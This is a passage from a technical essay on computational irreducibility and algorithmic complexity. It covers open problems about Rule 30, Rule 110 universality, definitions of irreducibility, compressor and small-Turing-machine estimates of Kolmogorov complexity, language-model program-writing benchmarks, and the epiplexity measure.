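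Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, rules out period one, the simplest kind of periodicity, for the remaining column. Under Rule 30, no column ever becomes constant if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of live cells. Under Rule 90, by contrast, if the starting row has only two live cells, one on each side of a dead cell, that cell stays dead forever. Condrey leaves all longer periods open, including period two.

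The evidence on the other two questions is mostly numerical. The first billion cells of the center column contain 500,025,038 ones, about 1.6 standard deviations more than the average for a fair coin. 0s and 1s are known to be equally likely if the starting row is random, but that doesn't settle what happens from a single live cell.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine reading the binary digits of n, lowest first, would need at least 8,191 states to give the nth cell of Rule 30's center column. A four-state machine of this kind can do the same for the column next to Rule 150's center. The result for Rule 30 doesn't exclude a larger machine or a different kind of shortcut.

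Whatever the answers, the column, like the digits of pi, has both a low K and a low Kt, since even direct simulation takes only about n² updates.

### Universality and P-completeness

Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1. The rule produces small structures that move across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook used these collisions to prove that Rule 110 is a universal machine, with the program encoded in the starting row.

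As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains, the proof first shows that a cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, then that Rule 110 can simulate that system. A cyclic tag system repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, depending on that symbol, may add a block to the end, taking the blocks from a fixed list in turn. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how to translate a Turing machine into a starting row with a central pattern between two repeating patterns that extend forever to the left and right.

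Universality makes some questions about Rule 110's infinite future undecidable. It doesn't determine how long it takes to find a cell's value at a given step, and Wolfram points out that it implies nothing about any particular starting row. Cook's simulation originally seemed to need exponentially many steps, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that a polynomial number is enough.

Their result implies that predicting Rule 110, which means finding the value of a cell after t steps from a given starting row, is P-complete. The problem can be solved in polynomial time, and every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly on a parallel computer. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps bounded by a power of log n, where n is the input size, with polynomially many processors. If Rule 110 could be predicted this quickly, every problem in P could be solved this quickly too. Most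 theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

P-completeness is therefore good evidence against a very large parallel speed-up that works for all starting rows. Even if the theorists are right, smaller speed-ups could still exist, such as a parallel method that takes √t steps, and some starting rows could still be easy. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from universality that finding a cell's value requires simulating every step in order. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, state more cautiously that nobody knows an efficient general parallel shortcut.

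### Defining irreducibility

A lookup table can speed up any rule, so no rule literally satisfies "no faster than running it". The table lists, for each of the 2^20 possible blocks of 20 cells, the middle ten cells five steps later, so one lookup replaces 50 updates. Making the table takes some work, but we can reuse it for any number of steps. A useful definition therefore has to ignore constant factors.

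Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, discuss several other difficulties:

- For any single n, a program that contains row n can print it immediately. The definition therefore has to concern one program that works for every n.
- Simulating an automaton takes about n² steps on a Turing machine with two tapes, but about n³ with their encoding on one tape. We have to fix the type of machine.
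- A program might compute slightly altered rows and correct only the last one. It doesn't pass through the automaton's exact states, but it hasn't found a shortcut either.
- Logical depth can't replace the definition. If a process outputs only 0 or 1 at each step, no single output is deep, even if there is no general way to predict the outputs.

Their definition compares a program with the most efficient simulator, which produces all the rows in order and takes T(n) steps to reach row n. A program is an approximation of this simulator if data r_1, r_2, … appear on its tape in order as it runs, and a fixed program P can turn each r_i into row i in F(i) steps, where F(i) grows more slowly than T(i)/i. The automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n is an approximation of this simulator.

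Zwirn and Delahaye prove that an irreducible automaton has no shortcut. Suppose some program M computes row n for all n. Since M is an approximation, we can make it print every row along the way by calling P on each r_i. The result is a simulator, so it takes at least on the order of T(n) steps. The n calls to P take negligible time compared with T(n), so M itself must also take at least on the order of T(n) steps.

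But the definition seems too strict for whole rows. Suppose a program simulates Rule 30 with all the 0s and 1s swapped, and swaps them back only in the last row. This program clearly follows the simulation, but restoring row i means changing 2i + 1 cells. That takes about as long as computing the row from the one before, so the program doesn't appear to count as an approximation. The definition works better for a single column, where P only has to change one cell. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with the powers of 2 in decimal notation and the sequence of primes, but they don't prove that any of these is irreducible.

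### What the time hierarchy theorem guarantees

The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need a lot of time. A two-tape Turing machine, for example, can solve some problems in n² log² n steps but not in n² steps. The proof constructs a problem on which every program limited to the shorter time gets at least one answer wrong. The theorem doesn't show whether a problem found another way, such as computing Rule 30's center column, is also hard.

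The theorem does give a weak limit for universal systems. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 needs about T² log T steps to simulate T steps of a Turing machine. If we could compute any cell's state at step t in far fewer than √t steps, whatever the starting row, we could get the results of T-step computations in far fewer than T steps, which the theorem rules out for some of them. So no shortcut as large as Rule 90's can work for every starting row of Rule 110. But the gap between √t and the t² updates of direct simulation is still wide, and the argument doesn't apply to the pattern that grows from a single live cell.

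### Neural networks as predictors

Wolfram also tried to train a neural network to predict Rule 30's center column, without success. More recent experiments train networks on many rules at once. (Automata also serve as training data in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026).)

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers on cellular automata with rows of 20 cells. Each cell's new value depended on five cells instead of three, giving about 4.3 billion possible rules. The network saw ten rows and had to predict a later one, under rules that weren't in its training data. A four-layer network predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row, 80% two steps ahead and less than 75% three or four steps ahead. Giving the network the rule raised accuracy to nearly 100% at two steps, but accuracy at three and four steps was still about 75%.

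Networks that learned to predict four future rows at once needed about 2 layers to predict one step ahead, 4 for two steps, 7 for three and 10 for four. We would expect this if the networks simulate the automaton, because a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used a similar task but counted a prediction as correct only if the whole row was right. A four-layer network scored 95% one step ahead, 40% two steps ahead and less than 25% beyond that. Making the network wider hardly helped, and predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers. But when the network learned to write out each intermediate row, accuracy stayed above 90% for all four steps.

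Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with Rule 110. Their four-layer network read a 24-cell row, lost access to it, and then had to output the state of the row's first cell after t steps of the rule. Accuracy fell rapidly as t increased, although the amount of information to remember stayed the same. Results improved when the network could process the row several times before losing access to it.

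These networks did better when they could carry out more steps and showed no sign of having found a shortcut, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Four steps ahead, a cell in Burtsev's task depends on only 17 starting cells, so for any one rule a table with 131,072 entries would give the answer. The failures show what the networks learned from limited training, whereas irreducibility is about how the work grows over arbitrarily many steps. A better test would compare networks on Rules 90 and 30 at, say, 64 steps, where Rule 90's answer depends on only two starting cells.

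### Coarse-graining

Even if exact prediction has no shortcut, we may be able to predict what we care about. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that describe automata on a larger scale. Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single coarse cell. They then look for a rule that takes the coarse row forward by one step for every N steps of the original. Coarse-graining the row and then applying the new rule must give exactly the same result as running the original automaton and then coarse-graining.

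Rule 146 is a simple example. Under this rule, a cell becomes live if all three cells are live, or if the cell itself is dead and exactly one of its neighbors is live. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a coarse cell is live if its whole block is live. Checking the possible predecessors shows that three adjacent live cells can only come from five live cells in the row before, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So a coarse cell is live after three steps exactly when it and both its coarse neighbors were live before. This is Rule 128, which is easy to predict because a coarse cell is live after t coarse steps exactly when all 2t + 1 coarse cells centered on it were live at the start.

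Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, using blocks of two to four cells. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30. They did find one for Rule 110, and according to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), the resulting rule is much simpler and predictable.

Coarse-graining works because many different rows look the same on the larger scale, and the differences between them may never affect the larger pattern. But it discards information. For Rule 146, a random block of three cells is live only one time in eight, so nearly all coarse cells are dead after a few steps, and we can learn little about the original pattern from the coarse rule. A coarse version of Rule 110 that is easy to predict can't in general preserve the output of the programs that Rule 110 runs, because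 otherwise we could use it to speed up those programs more than the time hierarchy theorem allows.

According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, Wolfram's larger claim is that irreducibility explains why scientists struggle to model and understand complex systems. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, we could never understand consciousness, since understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict or at least anticipate its outcome. But physicists understand the pressure of a gas without predicting where each molecule will go. Irreducibility would prevent understanding only if we couldn't answer our questions with any coarse description, and a proof that exact prediction is slow wouldn't establish that.

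Irreducibility also sets a minimum number of steps but not the time each step takes, so a fast computer can still simulate a slow irreducible process ahead of time. Weather forecasts do this with a coarse model of the atmosphere, and they lose accuracy mainly because small errors in the initial measurements grow. Wolfram's conjecture about exact prediction may well be true of Rule 30, but it gives much less reason to expect science to fail to explain complex systems.

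## Estimating complexity in practice: compressors and small Turing machines

Claims about depth and irreducibility concern the shortest or fastest programs for actual data, which nobody can compute in general. Researchers who want numerical values estimate them instead, most often with a file compressor such as gzip.

A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so its length is an upper bound on K. It doesn't give a lower bound, because there may be a shorter program that the compressor didn't find. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, points out that however long we search for shorter programs, and whatever margin of error we allow, the estimate will still be too high for infinitely many strings.

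Decompression is also fast. gzip restores a file in time roughly proportional to its length, so the compressed size is an upper bound on K^t even under a small time limit. The halting table's short programs are all extremely slow, so no compressor with fast decompression can shorten it much.

gzip also misses patterns that fast programs can produce. It replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. The binary digits of pi appear to repeat themselves no more than coin flips do, so gzip leaves a million of them at about a million bits, although a short, fast program can print them. The hard part is finding that program. A practical compressor has to work quickly, so it looks only for the few kinds of pattern its designers chose. They could add a formula for pi, but it would help only with pi.

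Vitányi defends the use of compressors by assuming that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no complicated mathematical constructs like pi. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that simple processes such as population growth can also produce sequences with no repeated stretches, and that most of the 332,000 sequences in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences have none. Vitányi's assumption may be reasonable for a collection of English texts, but it would fail badly for encrypted files, and a compressor's output doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

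The dispute over assembly theory involves the same limitation. Critics argue that the assembly index amounts to Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind gzip. If they are right, the index and a compressor would miss the same patterns, so agreement between them is no evidence that either approximates K. A better test would use objects with a known short program and little repetition, such as a chain of two kinds of unit that encodes the binary digits of pi.

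### Decompression time as a measure of depth

Zenil and Jean-Paul Delahaye have estimated a file's logical depth by timing its decompression. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) explain in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* that the significance level of this estimate is unknown, because nobody knows how far the compressed file is from the shortest program.

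A more serious problem is that gzip decompresses in time roughly proportional to the length of its output, so it can't give any string a depth much greater than its length. It would rate the halting table as shallow. For files of equal length, decompression time depends on how many references the decompressor has to follow, on the file format and on the computer. A file that mixes new material with references may take longer to restore than either all zeros or random bits. This resembles the pattern we expect from depth, but it doesn't show whether a long computation produced the file.

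For short strings, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér instead find the smallest Turing machine that prints the string and count its steps. This method needs no compressor, but it also has no significance level, so it is unstable in the same way as Bennett's first definition.

### Frequencies from small Turing machines

Compressors do badly on short strings. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that gzip reduced a megabyte of 8-bit speech recordings to 40% of its size, but 16-byte pieces only to 97%. Zenil reports that compressors give only two to four different values for 12-bit strings.

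Delahaye, Zenil and Fernando Soler-Toscano developed the coding theorem method for such strings. It estimates K(x) from the coding theorem, but replaces the probability that a universal machine prints x with the frequency of x among the outputs of small Turing machines. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) describes an early version. In the largest complete run, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, used machines with five states and two symbols:

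1. Start each machine on a blank tape and run it for up to 500 steps.
2. If it halts, record the string on the part of the tape that its head has visited.
3. Divide the number of machines that print x by the number that halt. The result is D(x).
4. Take −log D(x) as the estimate of K(x).

A five-state machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction has 22 possible values. Twenty of them write a symbol, move left or right and enter one of the five states, and the other two write a symbol and halt. There are therefore 22^10 = 26,559,922,791,424 machines. (The figure of 21^10 given earlier for busy beavers counts only one way of halting.)

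Soler-Toscano and colleagues didn't have to run every machine. Swapping a machine's left and right moves gives another machine that prints the reversed string, so only one of the two has to be run. Machines that halt on the first step can be counted without running them. This left 8 · 22^9 machines, or about 9.7 trillion, and 42% of those had no halting instruction. The run took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

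The table gives some of the results. The value for the alternating string comes from *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016).

| String | Frequency D | Estimate of K in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 2.51 |
| 00 | 0.0996 | 3.33 |
| 000 | 0.0237 | 5.40 |
| 0000 | 0.00410 | 7.93 |
| 0001 | 0.00343 | 8.19 |
| 010101010101 | 7.5 × 10^−9 | 26.99 |
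| 101101110011 | 2.2 × 10^−10 | 32.11 |

The order is plausible, but the values exceed the strings' lengths. A 12-bit string shouldn't need 32 bits, since a program can contain the string itself. Soler-Toscano and colleagues explain that a machine has to encode the string's length as well as its bits, and they suggest subtracting a constant from every value if this causes difficulties.

The frequencies behave like program lengths because machines that use fewer instructions have more equivalents. If a machine halts after using only k of its ten instructions, the other 10 − k can be anything, so 22^(10−k) machines behave identically. Each further instruction divides that number by 22, which adds about 4.5 bits to the estimate. Zenil's figures fit this fairly well. The estimate rises from 2.5 bits for strings whose smallest machine uses one instruction to 37.6 bits for those that need ten,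 an average increase of 3.9 bits per instruction. The method therefore measures program length in the language of five-state machines.

The 500-step limit causes some error because it is far below the fifth Busy Beaver value, which nobody had proved in 2012. Soler-Toscano and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated that only about 6 × 10^−173 of the halting machines run for more than 500 steps. But in their own sample of 12.3 billion machines, 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000, or about four in a billion, which contradicts that estimate. The machines missed by the limit are too few to affect the estimates for common strings, but they could considerably change those for some strings in the tables with estimates above 37 bits, or a frequency of about one in 190 billion.

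Because of this limit, the estimates are also closer to K^t than to K, and nobody has proved the coding theorem for K^t without extra assumptions.

### Comparisons between tables and with behavior

If the method measures something real, its results shouldn't depend much on which machines we run. Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared the five-state table with an earlier four-state table of 1,832 strings. The rank correlation was 0.93, and the estimates differed by at most 5.0 bits, or 2.8 bits among the most frequent quarter of the strings. Zenil reports similar rankings from cellular automata and from tag systems, which rewrite strings. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) reports that machines moving on a two-dimensional grid also give stable results.

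Some of this agreement is automatic. Longer strings are rarer in almost any such table, so comparing strings of different lengths raises the correlation. Symmetry also guarantees that a string, its reversal and the string with 0s and 1s swapped have the same frequency. Comparing the rankings of strings of equal length, after grouping these equivalents, would be more informative. Zenil says that the agreement is best for the most frequent strings, which are also the ones that already count as simple by human judgment and by compression.

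Psychologists have used the method to study how people judge randomness. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér discuss the well-known finding that people think HTTHTHHHTT is a more likely result of ten coin tosses than HHHHHTTTTT, although each has probability 1/1,024. Kahneman and Tversky explained this as a bias toward sequences that look typical of chance. Alternatively, people may be answering the different but sensible question of how likely it is that chance, rather than a simple rule, produced the sequence.

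Soler-Toscano and colleagues calculate this probability for a string x of l bits. They give chance and a small machine equal prior probabilities and assume that chance produces x with probability 2^(−2l), since the length isn't fixed in advance. The probability of chance is then

1/(1 + 2^(2l) · D(x)).

The formula gives a 99.6% probability that 101101110011 arose by chance and an 89% probability for 010101010101. This ranks the two strings correctly, but 89% is too high for a string that few people would attribute to chance. It is this high because D assigns so little weight to all 12-bit strings.

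Zenil's review cites dozens of papers that apply the method to human cognition but doesn't give their effect sizes. Even a very good fit would show only that the method matches people's sense of randomness. People might share its bias toward short local rules and still miss most of the patterns that lower a string's Kolmogorov complexity.

Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér also applied the method to the behavior of ants, fruit flies and rats, where the recorded sequences are too short for compressors. In the ant experiment, foragers took longer to tell other ants about more complicated routes through a maze. The earlier researchers had judged by eye which routes were complicated, and the method's estimates agreed with their judgments. The method is useful because it replaces intuition with a fixed rule, although the agreement doesn't show that the rule measures K.

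### Unknown constants and the choice of machine

Vitányi's main objection is that the coding theorem holds only up to a constant, which the method ignores. This constant has to include the length of the complicated decoder used in the proof. Vitányi expects that length to be much more than 100 bits, so the unknown error would be far larger than the complexities being estimated, which are below about 20 bits.

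Zenil replies that compressors have the same problem, since the length of the decompressor is just as arbitrary, and that the rankings have turned out to be more stable than the theory guarantees. Gregory Chaitin, who reviewed Zenil's doctoral thesis, also took the agreement between different kinds of machine as a sign that the choice matters less in practice than theorists had feared. The comparison with compressors is fair for short strings, but people normally use compressors on long files, and an error of a few thousand bits hardly matters in a file of a million bits. The stability of the rankings supports the method's ordering of strings, but not the number of bits it assigns to them.

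Vitányi also objects that a universal machine isn't necessarily suitable for defining K. A machine that runs a program only if it is written out twice is still universal, but it doubles every complexity, so the invariance theorem fails. Zenil answers that people construct such machines on purpose and that natural choices seem to behave well, but accepts that nobody has proved that they do.

A more technical objection concerns a formula in a later paper by Soler-Toscano and Zenil. Vitányi shows that its probabilities sum to infinity, whereas the coding theorem requires a sum of at most 1. This doesn't affect the table for five states, whose frequencies sum to 1 by definition. The lack of prefix-free programs isn't much of a problem for that table either, because we could choose each instruction at random when the machine first uses it, and the instructions chosen by the time it halts would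 form a self-delimiting program.

The remaining difficulty is that no fixed set of five-state machines on blank tapes is universal. The set prints fewer than 100,000 strings, while a universal machine can print every finite string. The coding theorem doesn't apply to the frequencies in such a set, so it can suggest the method but can't justify it. Zenil describes the method as motivated by algorithmic probability and doesn't claim that the two are identical, which seems right.

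Adding states would extend the complete list only slowly. Going from four states to five extended it from strings of 8 bits to strings of 11. There are about 3,600 times as many machines with six states as with five, so the same computers would need nearly two centuries for six states.

Vitányi prefers methods with provable guarantees. If we restrict the possible sources of the data to a suitable class, we can compute an estimate whose probability of being off by more than k bits shrinks exponentially as k grows. Other researchers have shown how to compute, in polynomial time, a short list of programs that always includes one almost as short as the shortest program for a given string. We can't in general tell which one it is, because some of the others may never halt. Zenil points out that neither approach had led to a practical tool.

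### Adding up blocks

To reach longer strings, Zenil and colleagues cut the data into blocks that the table covers. If the distinct blocks are x_1, x_2, … and block x_i occurs m_i times, the block decomposition method gives

BDM(x) = Σ_i (CTM(x_i) + log m_i),

where CTM(x_i) is the estimate from the coding theorem method. Repeating a block costs only the logarithm of the number of copies.

In a 64-bit string made of eight 0000 blocks and eight 1111 blocks, each kind of block contributes 7.93 + log 8 = 10.93 bits to the complexity estimate, for a total of 21.86 bits. The total is the same whether the blocks alternate or come in random order, although there are 12,870 possible orders and specifying one takes almost 14 bits.

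The missing bits add up in longer strings. With half a million blocks of each kind in random order, the formula gives 2 · (7.93 + 18.93), or about 54 bits, while K is about a million. The formula also underestimates K for coin flips. A million flips contain about 83,000 blocks of 12 bits, but there are only 4,096 different blocks, so even at 45 bits for each, the total can't exceed about 200,000 bits. Block decomposition therefore doesn't give an upper bound on K, unlike the size of a compressed file. The theorem by Zenil and colleagues allows for this by adding a term that depends on the number of possible arrangements, but the formula omits that term.

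Using overlapping blocks makes the result depend on the order of the blocks, but it also counts the same bits repeatedly. Zenil and colleagues slide a 12-bit window along the 18-bit string 010101010101010101. One block appears four times and its mirror image three times, which gives 26.99 + 26.99 + log 4 + log 3 = 57.6 bits. This is more than three times the string's length, even though the string is very simple.

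On long data, the table hardly matters, because its contribution stops growing once every possible block has appeared. After that, only the block counts change. Block entropy, a standard statistical measure of how evenly the blocks are distributed, uses the same counts. Zenil accepts that the method approaches Shannon entropy over long ranges unless someone extends the table, but says that it can't do much worse than entropy. It does do much worse in the example with a million blocks, where an ordinary entropy code would use one bit per block and arrive at the correct total of about a million.

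*Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new version of the method that describes some blocks by their relation to others. If one block is another with its 0s and 1s swapped, for example, the second adds only the length of the swap's description to the estimate. The method can also relate the programs that produce the blocks. For example, cellular automaton Rules 90 and 91 differ in a single bit of their rule tables, even if their patterns look very different. The paper proves that finding the best combination is NP-hard and outlines how to approximate it. The new formula keeps the same term for repeated blocks, so it still doesn't count the bits needed to put the blocks in order.

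### Programs written by language models

A language model can search for short programs directly. In the KoLMogorov Test, Yoran and colleagues give a model a sequence of bytes and ask for the shortest program that prints it. They then run the program and compare its output with the sequence. If the program is correct, its length is an upper bound on K in the chosen programming language, and this bound doesn't require estimating a probability. If the model fails, a short program may still exist.

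One example is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, made from a few lists of regularly spaced numbers and some arbitrary ones. gzip can't shorten it, but a program that builds the lists and joins them takes 320 bits.

The main tests used 128-byte pieces of speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, along with shorter sequences from randomly generated programs. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 54% of the text, 50% of the DNA and 45% of the artificial sequences. For every type of data, its correct programs were on average longer than the gzip version, and for text they were almost twice as long. Yoran and colleagues checked samples of correct programs by hand and found that more than 95% of those for natural data only repeated the input. The accuracy on natural data therefore mostly measures how reliably the model copies. Copying was also harder for longer pieces. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on 47%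 of 16-byte pieces of 8-bit speech but only 14% of 128-byte pieces. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Yoran and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million artificial sequences and the programs that had produced them. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs that took up 56% of the space gzip needed, but at most 0.1% of sequences from natural data. The comparison with gzip somewhat favors the model, because the researchers designed both the programming language and the code used to measure program size around the artificial data.

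The test stops every program after five seconds and otherwise ignores running time. It therefore measures something like K^t, with the limit set in seconds on a particular computer. It also doesn't count the length of the Python standard library, which every program can use.

Sakabe and colleagues mention another benchmark, SuperARC, which uses block decomposition to test how well AI models abstract and predict as the data become more complex. Where its scores depend on block decomposition, they also ignore the order of the blocks. Running a program and checking its output avoids this problem. It also uses what the model has already learned. A model that recognized the digits of pi could write a formula for them, whereas gzip would have to store every digit.

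## Epiplexity: structure that a time-limited learner can find

A compressor such as gzip can use only the kinds of pattern its designers built in, whereas a neural network learns patterns from the data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu, Yiding Jiang and colleagues proposed a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find in a dataset. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

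They begin with three classical results that seem to conflict with experience in machine learning. One is that deterministic processing can't add information. For any program f, K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, and Shannon entropy has a similar bound. Yet AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and, by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of knowledge in its weights.

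Symmetry of information implies that the order of the data shouldn't matter either. But language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.

Finally, a learner may have reason to contain more than the process that generated its data, even though no model can predict the data better on average than that process. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name revealed at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work out who did it from the clues. The author may not have needed to do this, having picked a murderer before writing the clues.

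All three results assume unlimited computing time.

### A two-part code with a time limit

A model P is here a program that defines a probability distribution over n-bit strings. Within T(n) steps, it must be able to draw a sample and also to compute the probability of any given string. For a random source X, let P* be the model that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's probabilities. This is a time-bounded two-part code. Epiplexity, S_T, and time-bounded entropy, H_T, are the two parts of the minimum:

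S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

In machine learning, X is a whole dataset. Suppose a 5,000-bit model encodes the dataset in 900,000 bits, for a total of 905,000, and a 50,000-bit model encodes it in 870,000, for a total of 920,000. If no other model has a smaller total, the epiplexity is 5,000 bits, the size of the first model.

The split can be unstable. If the longer model had encoded the data in 855,001 bits, the totals would differ by a single bit, and a change of universal machine could then raise the epiplexity from 5,000 to 50,000 bits. Epiplexity has no significance level, which for sophistication and logical depth at least shows how close such alternatives are.

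### The five test strings

The table assumes that n is known and that T is a polynomial large enough to compute pi. The definition is about random sources, so we treat the pseudorandom string as the output of a generator with a randomly chosen seed, and the zeros, pi and the halting table as sources that always produce the same string.

| Source | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
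| All zeros | constant | about 0 |
| Binary digits of pi | constant | about 0 |
| Pseudorandom output | about constant | about n |
| Coin flips | constant | about n |
| Halting table | together n, up to logarithmic factors | |

K is much lower for the pseudorandom string than for the coin flips, but here the two have nearly identical values. The generator isn't a valid model of its own output because, although it can draw samples quickly, it would have to find the seeds that produce a given string to compute that string's probability.

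No other fast model does much better than treating the output as coin flips. Suppose a model often saved 20 bits by giving the generator's output a probability of at least 2^−(n − 20). At most 2^(n − 20) strings can have that much probability, so coin flips would produce one of them less than once in a million tries. Checking the model's probability would then be a fast way to tell the generator's output from coin flips, which would break the generator. So the data part takes almost n bits. Since a constant-size model already achieves a total of n plus a constant, the shortest total leaves almost no bits for the model part, whose length is the epiplexity.

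If the seed is fixed, the best program contains it, so the epiplexity is a few hundred bits and the entropy is zero, even though no feasible search could find the seed. The definition limits how long the chosen program can run, but not how long it takes to find that program. I think this is the definition's most serious weakness as an account of what a learner can discover.

The same problem affects the proof that epiplexity can grow without limit. Finzi and colleagues consider a source that prints a random string x followed by F(x), where F is a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key. If one-way functions exist, then for some keys the best model's length is at least of order log n. This bound is very small, since log n is about 20 for a million-bit source. The structure is also a key that fast learners can't in general recover from examples. Only experiments support the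 much larger values for real data.

### Sophistication and depth

Sophistication also measures the structural part of a two-part description, but without a time limit. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a limit to its definition doesn't work. The structural part could be an interpreter that runs any program for t steps and then stops. Because this interpreter has a fixed length and always halts, every string would have the same small sophistication.

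Epiplexity prevents this by requiring models to compute probabilities. The corresponding model would be the time-bounded universal distribution Q^t, which is easy to sample from but whose probabilities are apparently infeasible to compute. With exponential time we could compute them, and a longer model that samples within t steps would then save at most a constant number of bits over Q^t. Fast sources can therefore have high epiplexity only when the learner lacks the time to compute Q^t.

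*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, an online explanation of the idea, gives the example of all theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can generate them by checking every string and keeping those that pass. A learner with less time would probably need a longer program that contains the most reusable parts of mathematics.

Logical depth measures the running time of nearly shortest programs, while epiplexity fixes the running time and measures description length. If a time limit excludes a deep string's short programs, we need a longer description, but the string's depth doesn't determine whether the extra bits belong to the model or to the data.

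### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Storing a network's weights directly would greatly overstate its information content, so they instead encode the training run, which the recipient can repeat to get the weights.

In prequential coding, the sender encodes each piece of training data with the current network, and both sides then train on it. This transmits the data and the final network together. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the final network would need for the same data:

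|P| ≈ Σ_i (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)),

where P_i is the network before it trains on the data Z_i, and P_M is the final network. The result is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. For example, suppose the loss averages 5 bits per token over the first million tokens and 3.5 over the next nine million, and ends at 3. The area is 2 million plus 4.5 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes. For random data the loss never falls, and for very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

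The subtraction isn't rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound. It also relies on symmetry of information, which fails under a time limit if one-way functions exist, so the implied program may be too slow. The area depends on the learner too. It would double if a badly chosen learning rate made a network take twice as many tokens to reach the same losses. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the settings that give the shortest total code.

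*Requential Coding* (2026) describes an actual code for the network, in which a student network learns from samples that a teacher network would produce. The student generates candidate batches, and the teacher accepts one under a rule that makes it a sample from the teacher's distribution. The recipient has the same student and can generate the same candidates, so the sender only has to identify the accepted one. If the relative entropy between teacher and student is k bits, this takes about k + log(1 + k) + 4 bits on average, regardless of how many bits it would take to encode the batch itself. For k = 10, that is about 17 bits.

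Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but both usually rank datasets similarly. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding. Its total code length is an upper bound on S_T + H_T, apart from small errors in estimating the loss. The total doesn't bound epiplexity separately, because a better program could divide its code length differently between the two terms.

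### Automata and the missing simulator

To test whether computation can create information, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on three elementary cellular automata. The input was a random row of 64 cells, and the target was the row 48 steps later. The dataset had 100 million tokens.

Rule 15 gave little epiplexity and little entropy. At each step it only shifts the row and swaps 0s and 1s, so the network quickly learned to predict it. Rule 30 gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity, because the loss never improved. Rule 54 produces small moving structures that collide. It gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity, and the loss kept falling as training continued.

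These results apply to transformers rather than to all programs within the time limit. A short program can simulate any of the three rules. For 100 million tokens, simulating 48 steps would take fewer than 5 billion cell updates, even if every token were a cell to be predicted. Training a network with only a million parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 6 × 10^14 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. With that many operations allowed, all three rules have a small constant epiplexity and almost no entropy under the definition. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error and expect such errors to be mostly minor, but this error accounts for the whole result for Rules 30 and 54.

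In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predict the final row of Rule 54 directly with networks that can write out the rows in between. At small computing budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity rose with the budget. Above some threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter code and the estimate dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule. Apparent structure can therefore turn out to be unnecessary when more computing time is available, though Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon for natural data at realistic budgets.

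The result also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

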